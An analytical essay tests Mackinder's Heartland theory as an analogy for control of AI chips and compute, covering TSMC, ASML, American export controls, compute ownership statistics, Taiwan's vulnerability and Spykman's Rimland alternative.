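# Mackinder's Heartland theory as an analogy for control of compute and chips

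## Mackinder's argument and the basic terms of AI hardware

The Heartland theory, proposed by the British geographer Halford Mackinder (1861–1947), holds that the interior of Eurasia, which no navy can reach, is the strongest position from which a state could try to dominate the rest of the world. Mackinder first made the case in a London lecture in 1904, gave it its best-known wording in a 1919 book, and revised it in 1943. More recently, a handful of essays and papers have applied the theory to artificial intelligence, replacing the Eurasian interior with AI chips, the factories that make them, or computing power in general. No school of thought has formed around the comparison. How well it works depends a good deal on which version of the theory is used, because the slogan most people remember is a stronger claim than the one Mackinder made in the lecture.

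### The lecture of 1904

Mackinder (1904) observed in *The Geographical Pivot of History* that European states had expanded overseas for four hundred years after Columbus against very little resistance, and that by 1900 they had claimed almost all the world's territory. He concluded that politics would from then on take place within "a closed political system" of worldwide scope, where a shock in one place would echo back from the far side of the globe. He compared this to a shell, which does far more damage when it bursts inside a building or ship than in an earthwork. Spencer Wilkinson, a writer on naval strategy who spoke after the lecture, instead compared world politics to a chessboard on which statesmen had used only a few squares half a century earlier but now had to consider the whole board with every move. In a closed system, a state can gain ground only at another's expense, so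 any lasting advantage of position matters more than it did before.

For Mackinder, such an advantage depended on mobility, the ability to move force and goods over distance. He argued that for a thousand years horse-riding peoples from Asia had come through the gap between the Ural mountains and the Caspian Sea to attack the settled peoples of Europe. He agreed in the discussion that they had probably not been very numerous, but their speed made up for it. They could reach roughly as far as the grassland extended, up to the forests and mountains. Then European sailors found the route round the Cape of Good Hope. Ships could now reach every ice-free coast of Eurasia and press on the steppe from behind, and Mackinder estimated that the sea surface and coastal lands open to Europe grew more than thirty-fold.

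Mackinder thought railways were tipping the balance back toward land power. Large parts of the steppe had neither timber nor accessible stone for building roads, so trains there directly replaced horses and camels. Russia had suffered from its lack of railways in the Crimean War of the 1850s. According to the historian Hal Brands in *The Eurasian Century, Part I*, British and French troops took three weeks to reach the front from home, while Russian troops from Moscow took three months. By 1904 Russia had a line of some 6,000 miles to Vladivostok and an army at the far end of it, in Manchuria. Mackinder thought this army showed the mobility of land power as well as the army Britain had recently sent to South Africa showed the mobility of sea power. He admitted that the Trans-Siberian was "a single and precarious line", but he expected railways to cover all Asia early in the twentieth century.

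Mackinder called the region that stood to gain the pivot area, and he drew its boundary by its rivers. The Volga, the Oxus and the Jaxartes run into salt lakes, while the Ob, the Yenisei and the Lena run into the frozen Arctic Ocean. These are six of the greatest rivers in the world, but none leads to a sea that merchant ships or warships could use all year. Of the 21 million square miles of Europe and Asia, some 9 million in the centre and north had no usable waterway to the ocean. Russia ruled most of this area.

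Mackinder drew two belts around the pivot area. The inner crescent, which both ships and armies can reach, held Germany, Austria, Turkey, India and China. The outer crescent lay across water and held Britain, Japan, the United States, Canada, South Africa and Australia. Two-thirds of the world's population lived on the margins, in Europe and on the monsoon coasts of Asia, on less than 7 million square miles. In *The Geographical Pivot of History*, a critical reading that shares Mackinder's title, the French geographer Yves Lacoste (2012) objects that a pivot is properly a point and that immense plains cannot be one. The word is odd, but Mackinder seems to have meant that the alliances of the other powers would keep turning around whoever held the interior.

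### Rail against sea

The economic half of Mackinder's argument compares the cost of moving goods by sea and by rail. Goods sent by sea usually have to be handled four times, at the factory, the export wharf, the import wharf and the inland warehouse, while goods sent entirely by rail are handled only twice, because the railway truck can run straight from the factory to the warehouse. Sea transport is cheap per mile, but the two extra handlings add to its cost, as does the rail journey from the port to an inland customer. Mackinder therefore reasoned that seaborne trade would reach into each continent only as far as the line where the two routes cost the same.

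Write *h* for the cost of one handling, *s* for the ocean freight, *c* for the rail freight from the nearest coast to the customer, and *R* for the through rail freight from the factory. Rail wins when

2*h* + *R* < 4*h* + *s* + *c*, that is, when *R* < *c* + 2*h* + *s*.

In an invented example, each handling costs 5 and the ocean freight costs 10. Rail is then cheaper if the through freight exceeds the cost of carriage from the port by less than 20. For a town that can bring goods up from its port for 8, the sea route costs 38 (20 for four handlings, 10 for the ocean freight and 8 from the port). Rail has only two handlings, which cost 10, so it is cheaper at any through freight below 28. Further inland, where carriage from the port costs 30, rail is cheaper at any through freight below 50. Mackinder's own example was coal. English coal, which came by ship, and German coal, which came overland,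 were said to compete on equal terms about midway through Lombardy.

The rule is sound within its limits, but the line it draws can move. Rail's margin is 2*h* + *s*, so cheaper handling or shipping pushes the line inland in favour of ships. If the handling cost in the example falls from 5 to 1, the margin drops from 20 to 12. The shipping container had a similar effect on real freight half a century after the lecture.

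The rule also does not by itself support Mackinder's further conclusion that a vast economic world, "more or less apart", would inevitably develop in the interior, beyond the reach of ocean trade. The interior would also need its own factories and customers. Mackinder expected it to get them because it had wheat, cotton, fuel and metals, and because the Russian population was growing, with more than 40 million people already living on the steppe. When he defended the point in the discussion, he also cited government policies that had little to do with geography. Russia, he said, was hastening its separation from oceanic competition by imposing tariffs and building its railways to a different gauge.

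### What the pivot state still lacked

Mackinder did not think that holding the pivot area was enough, though popular accounts tend to stop here, with Russia secure in its interior and connected by railways. He judged that Russia in 1904 was no match for the states around it, and he expected the pivot state always to be "great, but with limited mobility" compared with the coastal and island powers. It could strike by land in almost every direction but could not cross an ocean.

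To dominate the world, the pivot state would still need the balance of power to tip in its favour. It would then have to expand over the coastal lands of Eurasia, which held the people, the harbours and much of the industry. With the continent's resources and a coast, it could build fleets on a scale that no island state could match, and only then would "the empire of the world" be in sight. Mackinder thought an alliance of Germany with Russia might bring this about. He expected the threat of such an alliance to drive France to side with the sea powers, whose navies could land and supply armies in France, Italy, Egypt, India and Korea. These bridgeheads would force the continental allies to spend money on soldiers that they would rather have spent on ships.

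Mackinder's advice to a British audience followed from this, and it was calmer than his reputation suggests. Britain had to avoid being driven out of the coastal belt. If it kept its position there, it would be "fairly secure" whatever happened in the interior.

Lacoste calls Mackinder's thesis "strictly determinist and fairly rudimentary", but "strictly" is too strong. Mackinder tried to answer this charge in advance, near the start of the lecture, by saying that "Man and not nature initiates, but nature in large measure controls." Towards the end he added that the actual balance of power at any time also depended on the numbers, vigour, equipment and organisation of the competing peoples. When Leo Amery, a journalist and later a cabinet minister, argued from the floor that industry and invention would one day matter more than location, Mackinder readily granted that sea power rested on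 industrial wealth.

But Lacoste is right about the lecture's emphasis. Mackinder explains the Mongol conquests almost entirely by open grassland and fast horses. He says almost nothing about the Mongols' relays of post riders, their skill in taking over the Chinese administration, or the tribal rivalries that broke up their empires. Wilkinson made a related complaint that night. He said the nomads got as far as they did because the margin was divided and its governments were in decay, so they were a poor guide to the future. On this view, the strength of the coastal states mattered at least as much as the riders' mobility, and it is hard to separate the two using Mackinder's examples.

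### The formula of 1919 and the revision of 1943

The lines that made Mackinder famous come from *Democratic Ideals and Reality* (Mackinder, 1919), a book he wrote fifteen years later, at the end of the First World War. He imagined an "airy cherub" whispering to the Allied statesmen as they negotiated with the defeated enemy: "Who rules East Europe commands the Heartland." The cherub adds that whoever rules the Heartland commands the World-Island, and whoever rules the World-Island commands the world.

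Writers often date this formula to 1904. Classics of Strategy's headline, *On Halford J. Mackinder's The Geographical Pivot of History (1919)*, gives the lecture the date of the book, and the website Broad Horizon introduces its reprint of Mackinder with most of the formula, as though it summarized his lecture to the Royal Geographical Society. The lecture contains neither the formula nor the term World-Island, and it uses "heart-land" only in passing, as a description. *Mackinder's "heartland"* (Krause 2023), a study of how American journalists and politicians used the idea, places the theory in the 1919 book and traces its spread through newspapers, universities and military academies from 1939 onwards. Mackinder may have contributed to the confusion, since he wrote in the book's preface that the lecture had already "sketched" the World-Island and the Heartland.

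The book also changed the map. The World-Island is the single landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa, which railways and aircraft were now connecting. The Heartland is the old pivot area, extended well to the west. In the war just ended, land forces had closed the Baltic and the Black Sea to Allied fleets, so Mackinder added both seas and most of the land draining into them. He now considered whether a land power could keep warships out as well as where the rivers ran, so the Heartland's boundaries can change with mines, submarines and guns.

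Each link in the formula has its own argument behind it:

- **From East Europe to the Heartland.** By East Europe Mackinder meant everything east of a line from the Adriatic to the North Sea, with Berlin and Vienna on the eastern side. Most of it lay inside the enlarged Heartland already. It had the people that the empty interior lacked, including more than 100 million Russians west of the Volga, and no barrier stood between its plains and Siberia.
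- **From the Heartland to the World-Island.** A power in the interior could move against Europe, Arabia, India or China, though the mountains around Tibet made the last two much harder to reach. Fleets could not hit back at its base. If it also held Arabia, Mackinder thought, it could easily take Suez and with it the crossing point of the world's main routes.
- **From the World-Island to the world.** By his reckoning more than fourteen-sixteenths of humanity lived on the great continent, and nearly another sixteenth on Britain and Japan just off its shores. The Americas and Australia had about one-sixteenth. A state that could draw on the whole continent would build more ships than everyone else and find more sailors for them.

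Mackinder's book treats these steps as less automatic than the verb "commands" suggests. In *Mackinder's World*, the American lawyer Francis Sempa draws two conditions from Mackinder's historical examples. A land power beats a sea power only if it faces no serious rival on land and is rich enough to build the winning fleet. Napoleon had the resources, but he also faced Russia on land, and Britain survived him. Mackinder's remedy for 1919 was to keep any one power from controlling East Europe by setting up a tier of independent states between Germany and Russia.

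Mackinder published the last version of his theory, "The Round World and the Winning of the Peace", in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1943. RealClearHistory's *Revisiting Mackinder's 'Round World'* (2019) recounts that the journal's editors had invited Mackinder, then 82, to revisit the theory. He now treated the Heartland, roughly the territory of the Soviet Union, as a great natural fortress that finally had a garrison large enough to hold it. Its counterweight was the group of countries in western Europe and North America around the North Atlantic, which he called the Midland Ocean. Classics of Strategy describes the result as a balance between the two. His 1919 version, in which control of East Europe led step by step to control of the world, had no such counterweight.

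### The Soviet Union as a test

Soviet history after 1945 was close to a test of Mackinder's argument. The Soviet Union held nearly all of the original pivot area and controlled most of what Mackinder had meant by East Europe, including half of Berlin. It kept this position for more than forty years but never commanded the World-Island, let alone the world, and it broke up in 1991.

This refutes the formula of 1919 if the formula is read as a law. A defender might reply that Turkey, Iran and other parts of the enlarged Heartland stayed out of Soviet hands. But to save another link this way, the defender would have to give up the first, that whoever rules East Europe commands the Heartland.

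Mackinder's 1904 lecture fits the Soviet case better. It made world empire depend on taking the coastal lands, and the Soviet Union did not take them. Western Europe, Japan and South Korea were allied to the United States, which stationed troops in roughly the places Mackinder had called bridgeheads. India kept its independence, and China was a Soviet ally for about a decade and then a rival. Mackinder had told Britain that it would be fairly secure against a strong pivot state if the coasts were in other hands, and the United States and its allies were fairly secure in that situation.

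It is still weak support, because many theories predict that a state which fails to conquer its richest neighbours will fail to conquer the world. The lecture also doesn't account for the Soviet Union building a large ocean-going navy without first taking western Europe or Japan, or for its missiles, which could cross oceans without a fleet. Mackinder's theory is about horses, ships and trains, so it leaves out nuclear weapons, which probably did as much as any bridgehead to keep the line in Europe where it was.

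The decades before 1945 fit Mackinder's theory less well. Within two years of the lecture, Japan had beaten Russia in Manchuria, where the new railway was supposed to show what land power could do. Brands points out that for two generations the bids to dominate Eurasia came from Germany and Japan, on the edges of the continent, rather than from the pivot state. Brands still thinks the central theme is right, because the century's great conflicts were contests over Eurasia. But that claim is looser than Mackinder's. It would also hold if the coasts had been the main prize, as Nicholas Spykman, who called the coastal belt the Rimland, argued during the Second World War.

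### Compute, chips and the firms behind them

When Mackinder's argument is applied to AI, the chip industry takes the place of steppe and railways. *Compute* is processing capacity for training and running AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them. A *fab* is a factory that makes chips, and a *leading-edge chip* is made with the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production. Hardly any firm designs chips, manufactures them and builds the tools to make them. Designers, such as Nvidia in the United States, design the circuits and sell the finished chips but own no fabs. Manufacturers, above all the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), build those circuits in patterned layers on discs of silicon. Toolmakers supply the fabs' machines. The finest layers require machines for *EUV lithography*, which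 print the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light. This light has a very short wavelength, so it can print smaller features than the light in older machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. An AI chip designed in the United States is therefore usually made in a Taiwanese fab using Dutch machines.

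## The case that chips and compute are the new pivot

Writers who apply Mackinder's theory to AI disagree about what the new pivot is. Frank Rose, a former American arms control official who had been reminded of Mackinder by an article by Brands, argued in Defense News in August 2025 that it is a set of technologies, "not a place". His list includes AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, biotechnology, outer space and undersea cables. By the end of the article, he instead describes the pivot as "a constellation of labs, startups, and academic institutions". Rose calls these technologies the modern equivalents of railways and battleships. That comparison is reasonable, but Mackinder's pivot was a region, and railways were his reason for thinking it was about to matter more.

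Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument in *The Technological Pivot of History*, an essay published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in March 2024. He argues that power now rests "not only on landmasses" but also on the ability to exploit accelerating innovation. He mentions chips only in passing, citing the Dutch chokepoint in chipmaking alongside Gulf AI programmes and Turkish drones. Mackinder assumed a closed world in which one state's gain was another's loss, but Soliman thinks technology could bring shared gains as well as inequality. If he is right, a technological lead is still worth having, but it is much less like holding a fortress.

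Markovska (2026) argues in a Bulgarian article, *From Territorial to Digital Heartland*, that whoever controls the "digital heartland" of data, algorithms, data centres and networks gains a geopolitical advantage. Cybersecurity, encryption and guards protect this heartland, as deserts and frozen rivers protected Mackinder's. It has no fixed location, because satellites and cloud services let a state exert influence far beyond its borders. Markovska calls the idea a conceptual metaphor.

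One of her examples does have a location. China is building large data centres in its thinly populated interior. One of Huawei's, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, is near the edge of the steppe that Mackinder's horsemen came from. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the Horinger centre's computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

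In *‘Great Wall of Democracy’*, the columnist Richard Heydarian recalls Mackinder's claim about the Heartland and then suggests that today "whoever controls Taiwan controls the world economy". He compares TSMC's importance with that of Saudi Arabia in the age of oil.

### Amery's objection

Leo Amery put much of Rose's case to Mackinder in the discussion after the 1904 lecture. Amery thought the sea was still better for moving troops than anything except "fifteen or twenty parallel lines of railway". But the Wright brothers had made their first powered flight less than six weeks earlier, and he expected aircraft to join ships and trains sooner or later. Then, he said, "a great deal of this geographical distribution must lose its importance". He expected victory to go to the states with the greatest industrial base and "the power of invention and of science", whether they lay in the centre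 of a continent or on an island.

Mackinder replied that Amery had not allowed for the size of modern armies. He said that no navy could move the largest of them, while the Germans had marched nearly a million men into France and supplied them by rail. He accepted the point about industry but used it to support his own theory, arguing that great industrial wealth in Siberia and European Russia, together with the conquest of some coastal lands, would give the pivot state the means to build its fleet. He thus assumed that a state in the right position would acquire industry in time. He did not answer the point about aircraft, although in the lecture he had described ocean shipping as the widest mobility possible "short of a winged mobility".

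Rose is on Amery's side of this exchange. He wants more money for basic research, closer ties between government and universities, better military procurement and easier immigration for scientists, all of which would help a state wherever it is. He also says that technological advantage, unlike a landmass, is not fixed and needs constant renewal. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that early advances can bring "long-lasting dominance", as the Heartland was supposed to. Soliman, who ranks talent and adaptability above territory, is also on Amery's side. Both may well be right about power, but if so, they have argued against a geographical theory while invoking Mackinder.

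The version of the analogy centred on Taiwan keeps Mackinder's emphasis on geography. Leading-edge fabs stand in very few places, nobody can move them in a crisis, and an army could at least occupy the land they stand on. But Mackinder chose the Heartland because sea power could not reach it, and ships can reach Taiwan from every side. Readers can still check this version, because it is about a specific place and includes a reason that place matters.

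### A chain of three links

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. The following chain is a reconstruction, modelled on the formula of 1919:

1. Who controls the fabs and their tools controls compute.
2. Who controls compute leads in AI.
3. Who leads in AI gains decisive power.

The first link assumes that the best chips have no good substitute, that new chips matter more than those already installed, and that a government can direct what private firms sell and to whom. The word "controls" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the power to deny chips to others or the power to use them oneself. The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a machine to a Chinese fab, but this does not give Dutch data centres any more chips. The argument can proceed only if the same state has both powers.

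The second link assumes that compute is the scarce ingredient in AI, so that good algorithms, data and engineers cannot make up for a serious shortage of it. It also requires that a laggard cannot simply copy the leader, whether by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may obtain and run, or by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The last link in the argument requires the most assumptions. A lead in AI has to turn into wealth and military strength before others catch up, and rivals have to let it happen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a bold version of this. Highly capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce, so a state could in effect turn capital into labour, and its power would depend on how good its AI was and how many chips it had to run it on. At the extreme, AI might yield weapons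 that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent and give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. This is roughly the power Mackinder thought the ruler of the World-Island would have. However, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a project that came close.

A chain like this is weaker than it sounds because all three links have to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance, the whole chain would hold only about half the time.

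### Who makes the chips

The evidence for the first link is good, at least on concentration. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, credits TSMC with more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, finds that the company makes almost every leading AI chip. Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC, but neither is close to it in advanced chips. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes Samsung as the other major company that combines leading-edge manufacturing with large-scale memory production, and Intel as a firm trying to win more outside customers for its fabs.

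The supply of chipmaking tools is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, and Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* describes the Netherlands as having exclusive control of them. A fab also needs machines to etch, deposit and inspect layers, and Marciniak points out that one missing class of machine can stop the whole line. The finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. This memory has only three large suppliers: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC is also important in the packaging that joins memory and processor.

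Control of new production matters partly because the world's stock of chips is growing too fast for a state to rely for long on those it already has. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the usual unit) and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of compute is less than a year old, since 1 − 1/3.3 is roughly 0.7.

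Suppose a state holds 10 per cent of the world's compute and then gets no new chips, while everyone else keeps up the pace. A year later its share is

10 / (10 + 90 × 3.3) ≈ 3 per cent,

and after two years it is about 1 per cent. The state has lost nothing it owned, but it has dropped out of the race. This is probably the best argument for the first link. It works only when one state loses its supply and the others keep theirs, so it favours a state that can choose who gets the chips over one that can merely stop the fabs.

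### Who designs them and where they run

Taiwan makes the chips, but American companies design most of them. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's count, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. As one would expect from the first link, Huawei can design AI chips but struggles to make enough good ones, because American export controls restrict the main ways it could improve and expand production. These controls ban or require licences for the sale of listed goods and technology abroad.

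Most of the chips also end up in the United States. Using customs records and domestic production data, Epoch AI estimated in a report from October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, including chips made in China. The remaining 18 per cent or so was in all other countries, including Taiwan. Stanford HAI counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this is a rougher measure because it counts small and huge data centres equally.

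Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5 per cent, less than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. This figure excludes smuggled chips. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts smuggling into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Chips have evidently reached China despite export controls, but not in large enough numbers to close the gap with the United States.

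The owner of a supercomputer also need not be its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of these machines remotely, so a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that a company with its headquarters in one country may build its data centres in another. On Mackinder's steppe, by contrast, the army that held the ground could also use the railway.

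Taken literally, the first link implies that Taiwan should be the leading power in compute because it has the fabs, and it plainly is not. A defender can reply that Taiwan does not really control its fabs, because they depend on Dutch machines, American software and foreign customers. That is reasonable, but it separates control from the fabs' location, which was the geographical part of the argument. The United States is a better candidate. It has most of the compute on its soil, its companies own and design most of the chips, and its export controls have slowed the main Chinese competitor. But it lacks enough leading-edge production of its own.

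### The dependence on Taiwan

This gap worries Hendrycks and colleagues. They call Taiwan a "critical chokepoint" because the world has no other source of high-end AI chips, and they report that many analysts see at least a 10 per cent chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade. They think an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. They say China has been investing as much in its own chip industry each year as the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises domestic fabs, provides in total. China could then overtake the West and might end up as "a unipolar force". Hendrycks and colleagues draw their own historical comparison with uranium, but their argument contains all three links of Mackinder's chain, with Taiwan in the place of East Europe.

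Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that the West would suffer more is open to doubt. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. The two claims do not quite contradict each other, since Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole economy and Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about AI. But even in AI, any Chinese lead would take time to emerge. If TSMC's fabs stopped, Huawei's small output might become a large share of the remaining chip production, yet the United States would still have about seven times as much installed compute as China. That stock would lose its value more slowly than in the example above, because nobody else would be adding new chips at the old pace.

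As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to build advanced fabs at home, with subsidies to cover the higher cost. They compare this to the uranium enrichment plants that the United States built at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. The advice seems sensible, but it shows how much the analogy differs from Mackinder's theory, since a British government that feared Russia's hold on Siberia could not have built a substitute for that territory at home.

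### How American politicians used the Heartland

Krause traces how Americans have borrowed Mackinder's vocabulary before. In October 1939, a month after Germany attacked Poland, the journalist Richard Stokes told readers of Washington's *Evening Star* that Mackinder's idea had inspired the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union. The idea had supposedly reached Hitler through Karl Haushofer, a German writer on geopolitics who did admire Mackinder's lecture. Stokes also mentioned an institute that Haushofer was said to run in Munich. By 1941 a magazine article reprinted in *Reader's Digest* claimed that a thousand Nazi scientists, technicians and spies worked under him. The institute that planned Germany's conquests was a myth, and Krause finds no evidence that Haushofer or the heartland theory had a crucial influence on those conquests. But the myth was still useful to another *Evening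 Star* journalist, who in October 1941 held up the Munich institute as an example for the new American intelligence office.

After the war, American politicians applied the same theory to a new enemy, Russia. Senator J. William Fulbright argued for a European federation in a lecture that he asked to have printed in the Congressional Record in January 1948. He warned that if Russia took western Europe, it would control "not only the heartland but the whole world island". That June, Edward Bartlett, who represented Alaska in the House of Representatives, told his colleagues that newer theory recognised two heartlands, the second in North America. Because the shortest distance between the two lay across the Arctic, he said, Alaska deserved a place "of primary importance" in national defence. He described Mackinder's own Heartland only as "a certain land mass". Krause concludes that the word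 "heartland" was no longer tied to a particular region and could now be applied to almost any threat, and that it helped to justify American intervention abroad against the arguments of those who wanted to stay out.

Fulbright, Bartlett and Rose each used the analogy to argue that world power depends on something they already wanted: European federation for Fulbright, the defence of Alaska for Bartlett, and research budgets and universities for Rose. The meaning of "heartland" has also moved away from a region, and Markovska's heartland has no fixed location. When quantum computers, satellites, university laboratories and Taiwanese fabs can all be called the new pivot, the comparison gives little help in deciding which of them matters most.

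But a claim can be useful to the person making it and still be true. Bartlett was right that the shortest route for bombers lay over the Arctic, and this did not depend on Mackinder's theory. Fulbright's fear for western Europe came close to Mackinder's own condition of 1904, that the pivot state must first take the coasts. Stokes got a fact wrong, and anyone who looked into the Munich institute could have found that out. Claims about chips can be checked in the same way. TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and the figure is accurate even when the person quoting it wants a subsidy for a fab.

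## The case that power lies at coastal chokepoints instead

Taiwan's fabs, ASML's factory and South Korea's memory plants are all on or just off the edge of Eurasia, far from Mackinder's Heartland. In the 1940s Nicholas Spykman, a Dutch-born professor of international relations at Yale, argued that this edge mattered more than the interior. If he was right, writers who apply Mackinder's theory to chips may be using the wrong geographical theory.

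### Spykman's Rimland

Spykman made his case in *America's Strategy in World Politics* (1942) and the posthumous *The Geography of the Peace* (1944). He thought Mackinder had overrated the Heartland. Russia was still largely a farming country, and its industry lay mostly west of the Urals. The ice and high mountains around the interior kept navies out, but they also made it hard for armies and goods to get out. The coastal belt, which Spykman called the Rimland, had most of the world's people and a large share of its industry, and it could use both land and sea. He answered Mackinder's formula with his own: whoever controls the Rimland rules Eurasia, and whoever rules Eurasia "controls the destinies of the world".

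Spykman also disputed Mackinder's account of history as a long contest between land power and sea power, pointing out that the two had often fought on the same side. Britain and Russia were allies against Napoleon, and against Germany in 1914 and again from 1941, each time because a state on the coastal belt was trying to dominate the others.

Spykman's formula is harder to test than Mackinder's, because no state has ever controlled the whole Rimland. The belt runs from western Europe through the Middle East and India to Korea, and it includes countries that have fought each other repeatedly. Spykman wanted the United States to prevent any single power from uniting it. In practice this is close to Mackinder's 1904 advice to Britain to keep a footing on the coasts, and the two men disagreed mainly about where the danger would come from.

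### A map of chokepoints

*Mackinder, Redrawn*, an April 2026 essay from the University of Washington, updates Spykman's argument. It argues that power is now concentrated at about a dozen chokepoints, nearly all on the Rimland and each small enough to fit on "one campus, one strait, one mine". Its examples include TSMC, ASML, the Korean fabs, Suez, Malacca, the cables under the Red Sea, and the Strait of Hormuz, which is 39 kilometres wide and carries a fifth of the world's seaborne oil. On this view, the world is "lumpier" than Mackinder thought, and whoever holds the most chokepoints has the most power without commanding the world.

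Part of this pattern comes from the choice of examples. Straits and undersea cables are bound to be on coasts, so any list that includes them will favour the coast. None of the examples in the main argument is American, although American firms design most AI chips and the dollar dominates world finance. Mackinder's map puts the United States in the outer crescent. Strictly, Taiwan belongs there too, because Japan ruled it at the time and Mackinder put Japan in the outer crescent.

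The essay is also inconsistent about the interior. It counts Bayan Obo, a mining complex in Inner Mongolia, as a chokepoint for rare earths, but sets the Heartland's resources aside because "inputs are not decision points". China has since used rare earths to extract concessions from the United States, so this input is evidently a decision point.

The number of chokepoints a state controls is a poor measure of its power. Controlling Suez, Malacca and Hormuz would not enable a state to make an EUV lithography machine. A state's power over a rival depends largely on what the rival can do without, and for how long.

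### Taiwan compared with the Heartland

Taiwan has none of the Heartland's shelter from the sea. It is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the narrowest point, and it imports nearly all its fuel by ship. A hostile navy could stop the fabs without invading, by turning back the gas tankers that supply the power stations.

In the discussion after Mackinder's lecture, Spencer Wilkinson argued that an island state could hold the balance between divided continental powers, as Britain had done, and he saw no reason why Japan should not do the same in Asia. But he added the condition that the island keep up its naval power. He might therefore have objected to extending the argument to Taiwan, which relies on the American navy and has no treaty obliging the United States to fight for it.

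The pivot area's size also matters, because its ruler could lose much of it and keep fighting, as Russia did after Napoleon reached Moscow. TSMC's most advanced fabs, by contrast, are at a handful of sites along Taiwan's west coast.

Mackinder also assumed that the Heartland would be worth as much to a conqueror as to its present owner. Near the end of the lecture, he stressed that the position would be just as important if another state replaced Russia in the interior. This is plausible for wheat, coal and metals, which remain whoever controls the land, but much less plausible for a fab.

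### What a captured fab would yield

A leading-edge fab needs constant supplies and technical support from abroad. ASML's engineers maintain its EUV machines with parts from many countries, Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and American companies provide other essential tools and the software that the fab's customers use to design their chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its fabs unable to operate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan.

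Liu had a reason to say this, since an attacker who believed him would expect to gain less. But two Chinese companies have already been through a milder version of what he described. In 2018 the United States barred its firms from supplying Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker that was starting up a new fab. The American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the project stalled within months. In 2022 Yangtze Memory, a larger firm, lost its American engineers in the same way. It cut staff and delayed its expansion, but its fabs kept running, and it bought more Chinese tools.

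Yangtze Memory already had working production lines and experienced people, while Jinhua was still learning. A captured TSMC fab would resemble Yangtze Memory if most of its staff stayed and the fighting spared the buildings. Both are large assumptions. The fab would also depend on EUV machines, which no Chinese supplier could replace or fully service. If nobody had sabotaged the machines, output would probably shrink over weeks or months as parts and chemicals ran out, with the most advanced lines failing first.

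Even an inoperable fab would be useful to China, whose engineers could take the machines apart, study TSMC's process records, and try to recruit or coerce the people who wrote them. That might save China years of work, but it would not give China the world's chip supply the day after the invasion, contrary to the slogan about controlling Taiwan.

Using a chokepoint therefore takes far more than denying it to others. To use TSMC, a state needs intact fabs, willing staff and the cooperation of suppliers in several other countries. A blockade or a few missiles would be enough to deny it to others. Taiwan could also disable the fabs itself. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. Several governments could shut the fabs down, but none could run them alone. Mackinder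 expected the Heartland to strengthen whoever ruled it, whereas a ruined fab strengthens a state only in relative terms, because others lose too. China would share the loss, since its industries use many Taiwanese chips.

### Power over hubs

If capture yields so little, power over chips must come from somewhere else. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on occupying anything. International networks for money, information and goods tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

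A state with authority over the hub also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the orders. Farrell and Newman compare two networks to show this. If they agree, the United States and its allies can collect information from the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, and can exclude a country from it. On the internet, the United States can collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

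This explains why the United States has more say over AI chips than Taiwan does, which the chain of three links could not. The American government has authority over Nvidia and over firms whose tools and software TSMC cannot do without, so it can forbid the sale to China of a chip that has never been on American soil. It needs Dutch help to block sales of EUV machines to China.

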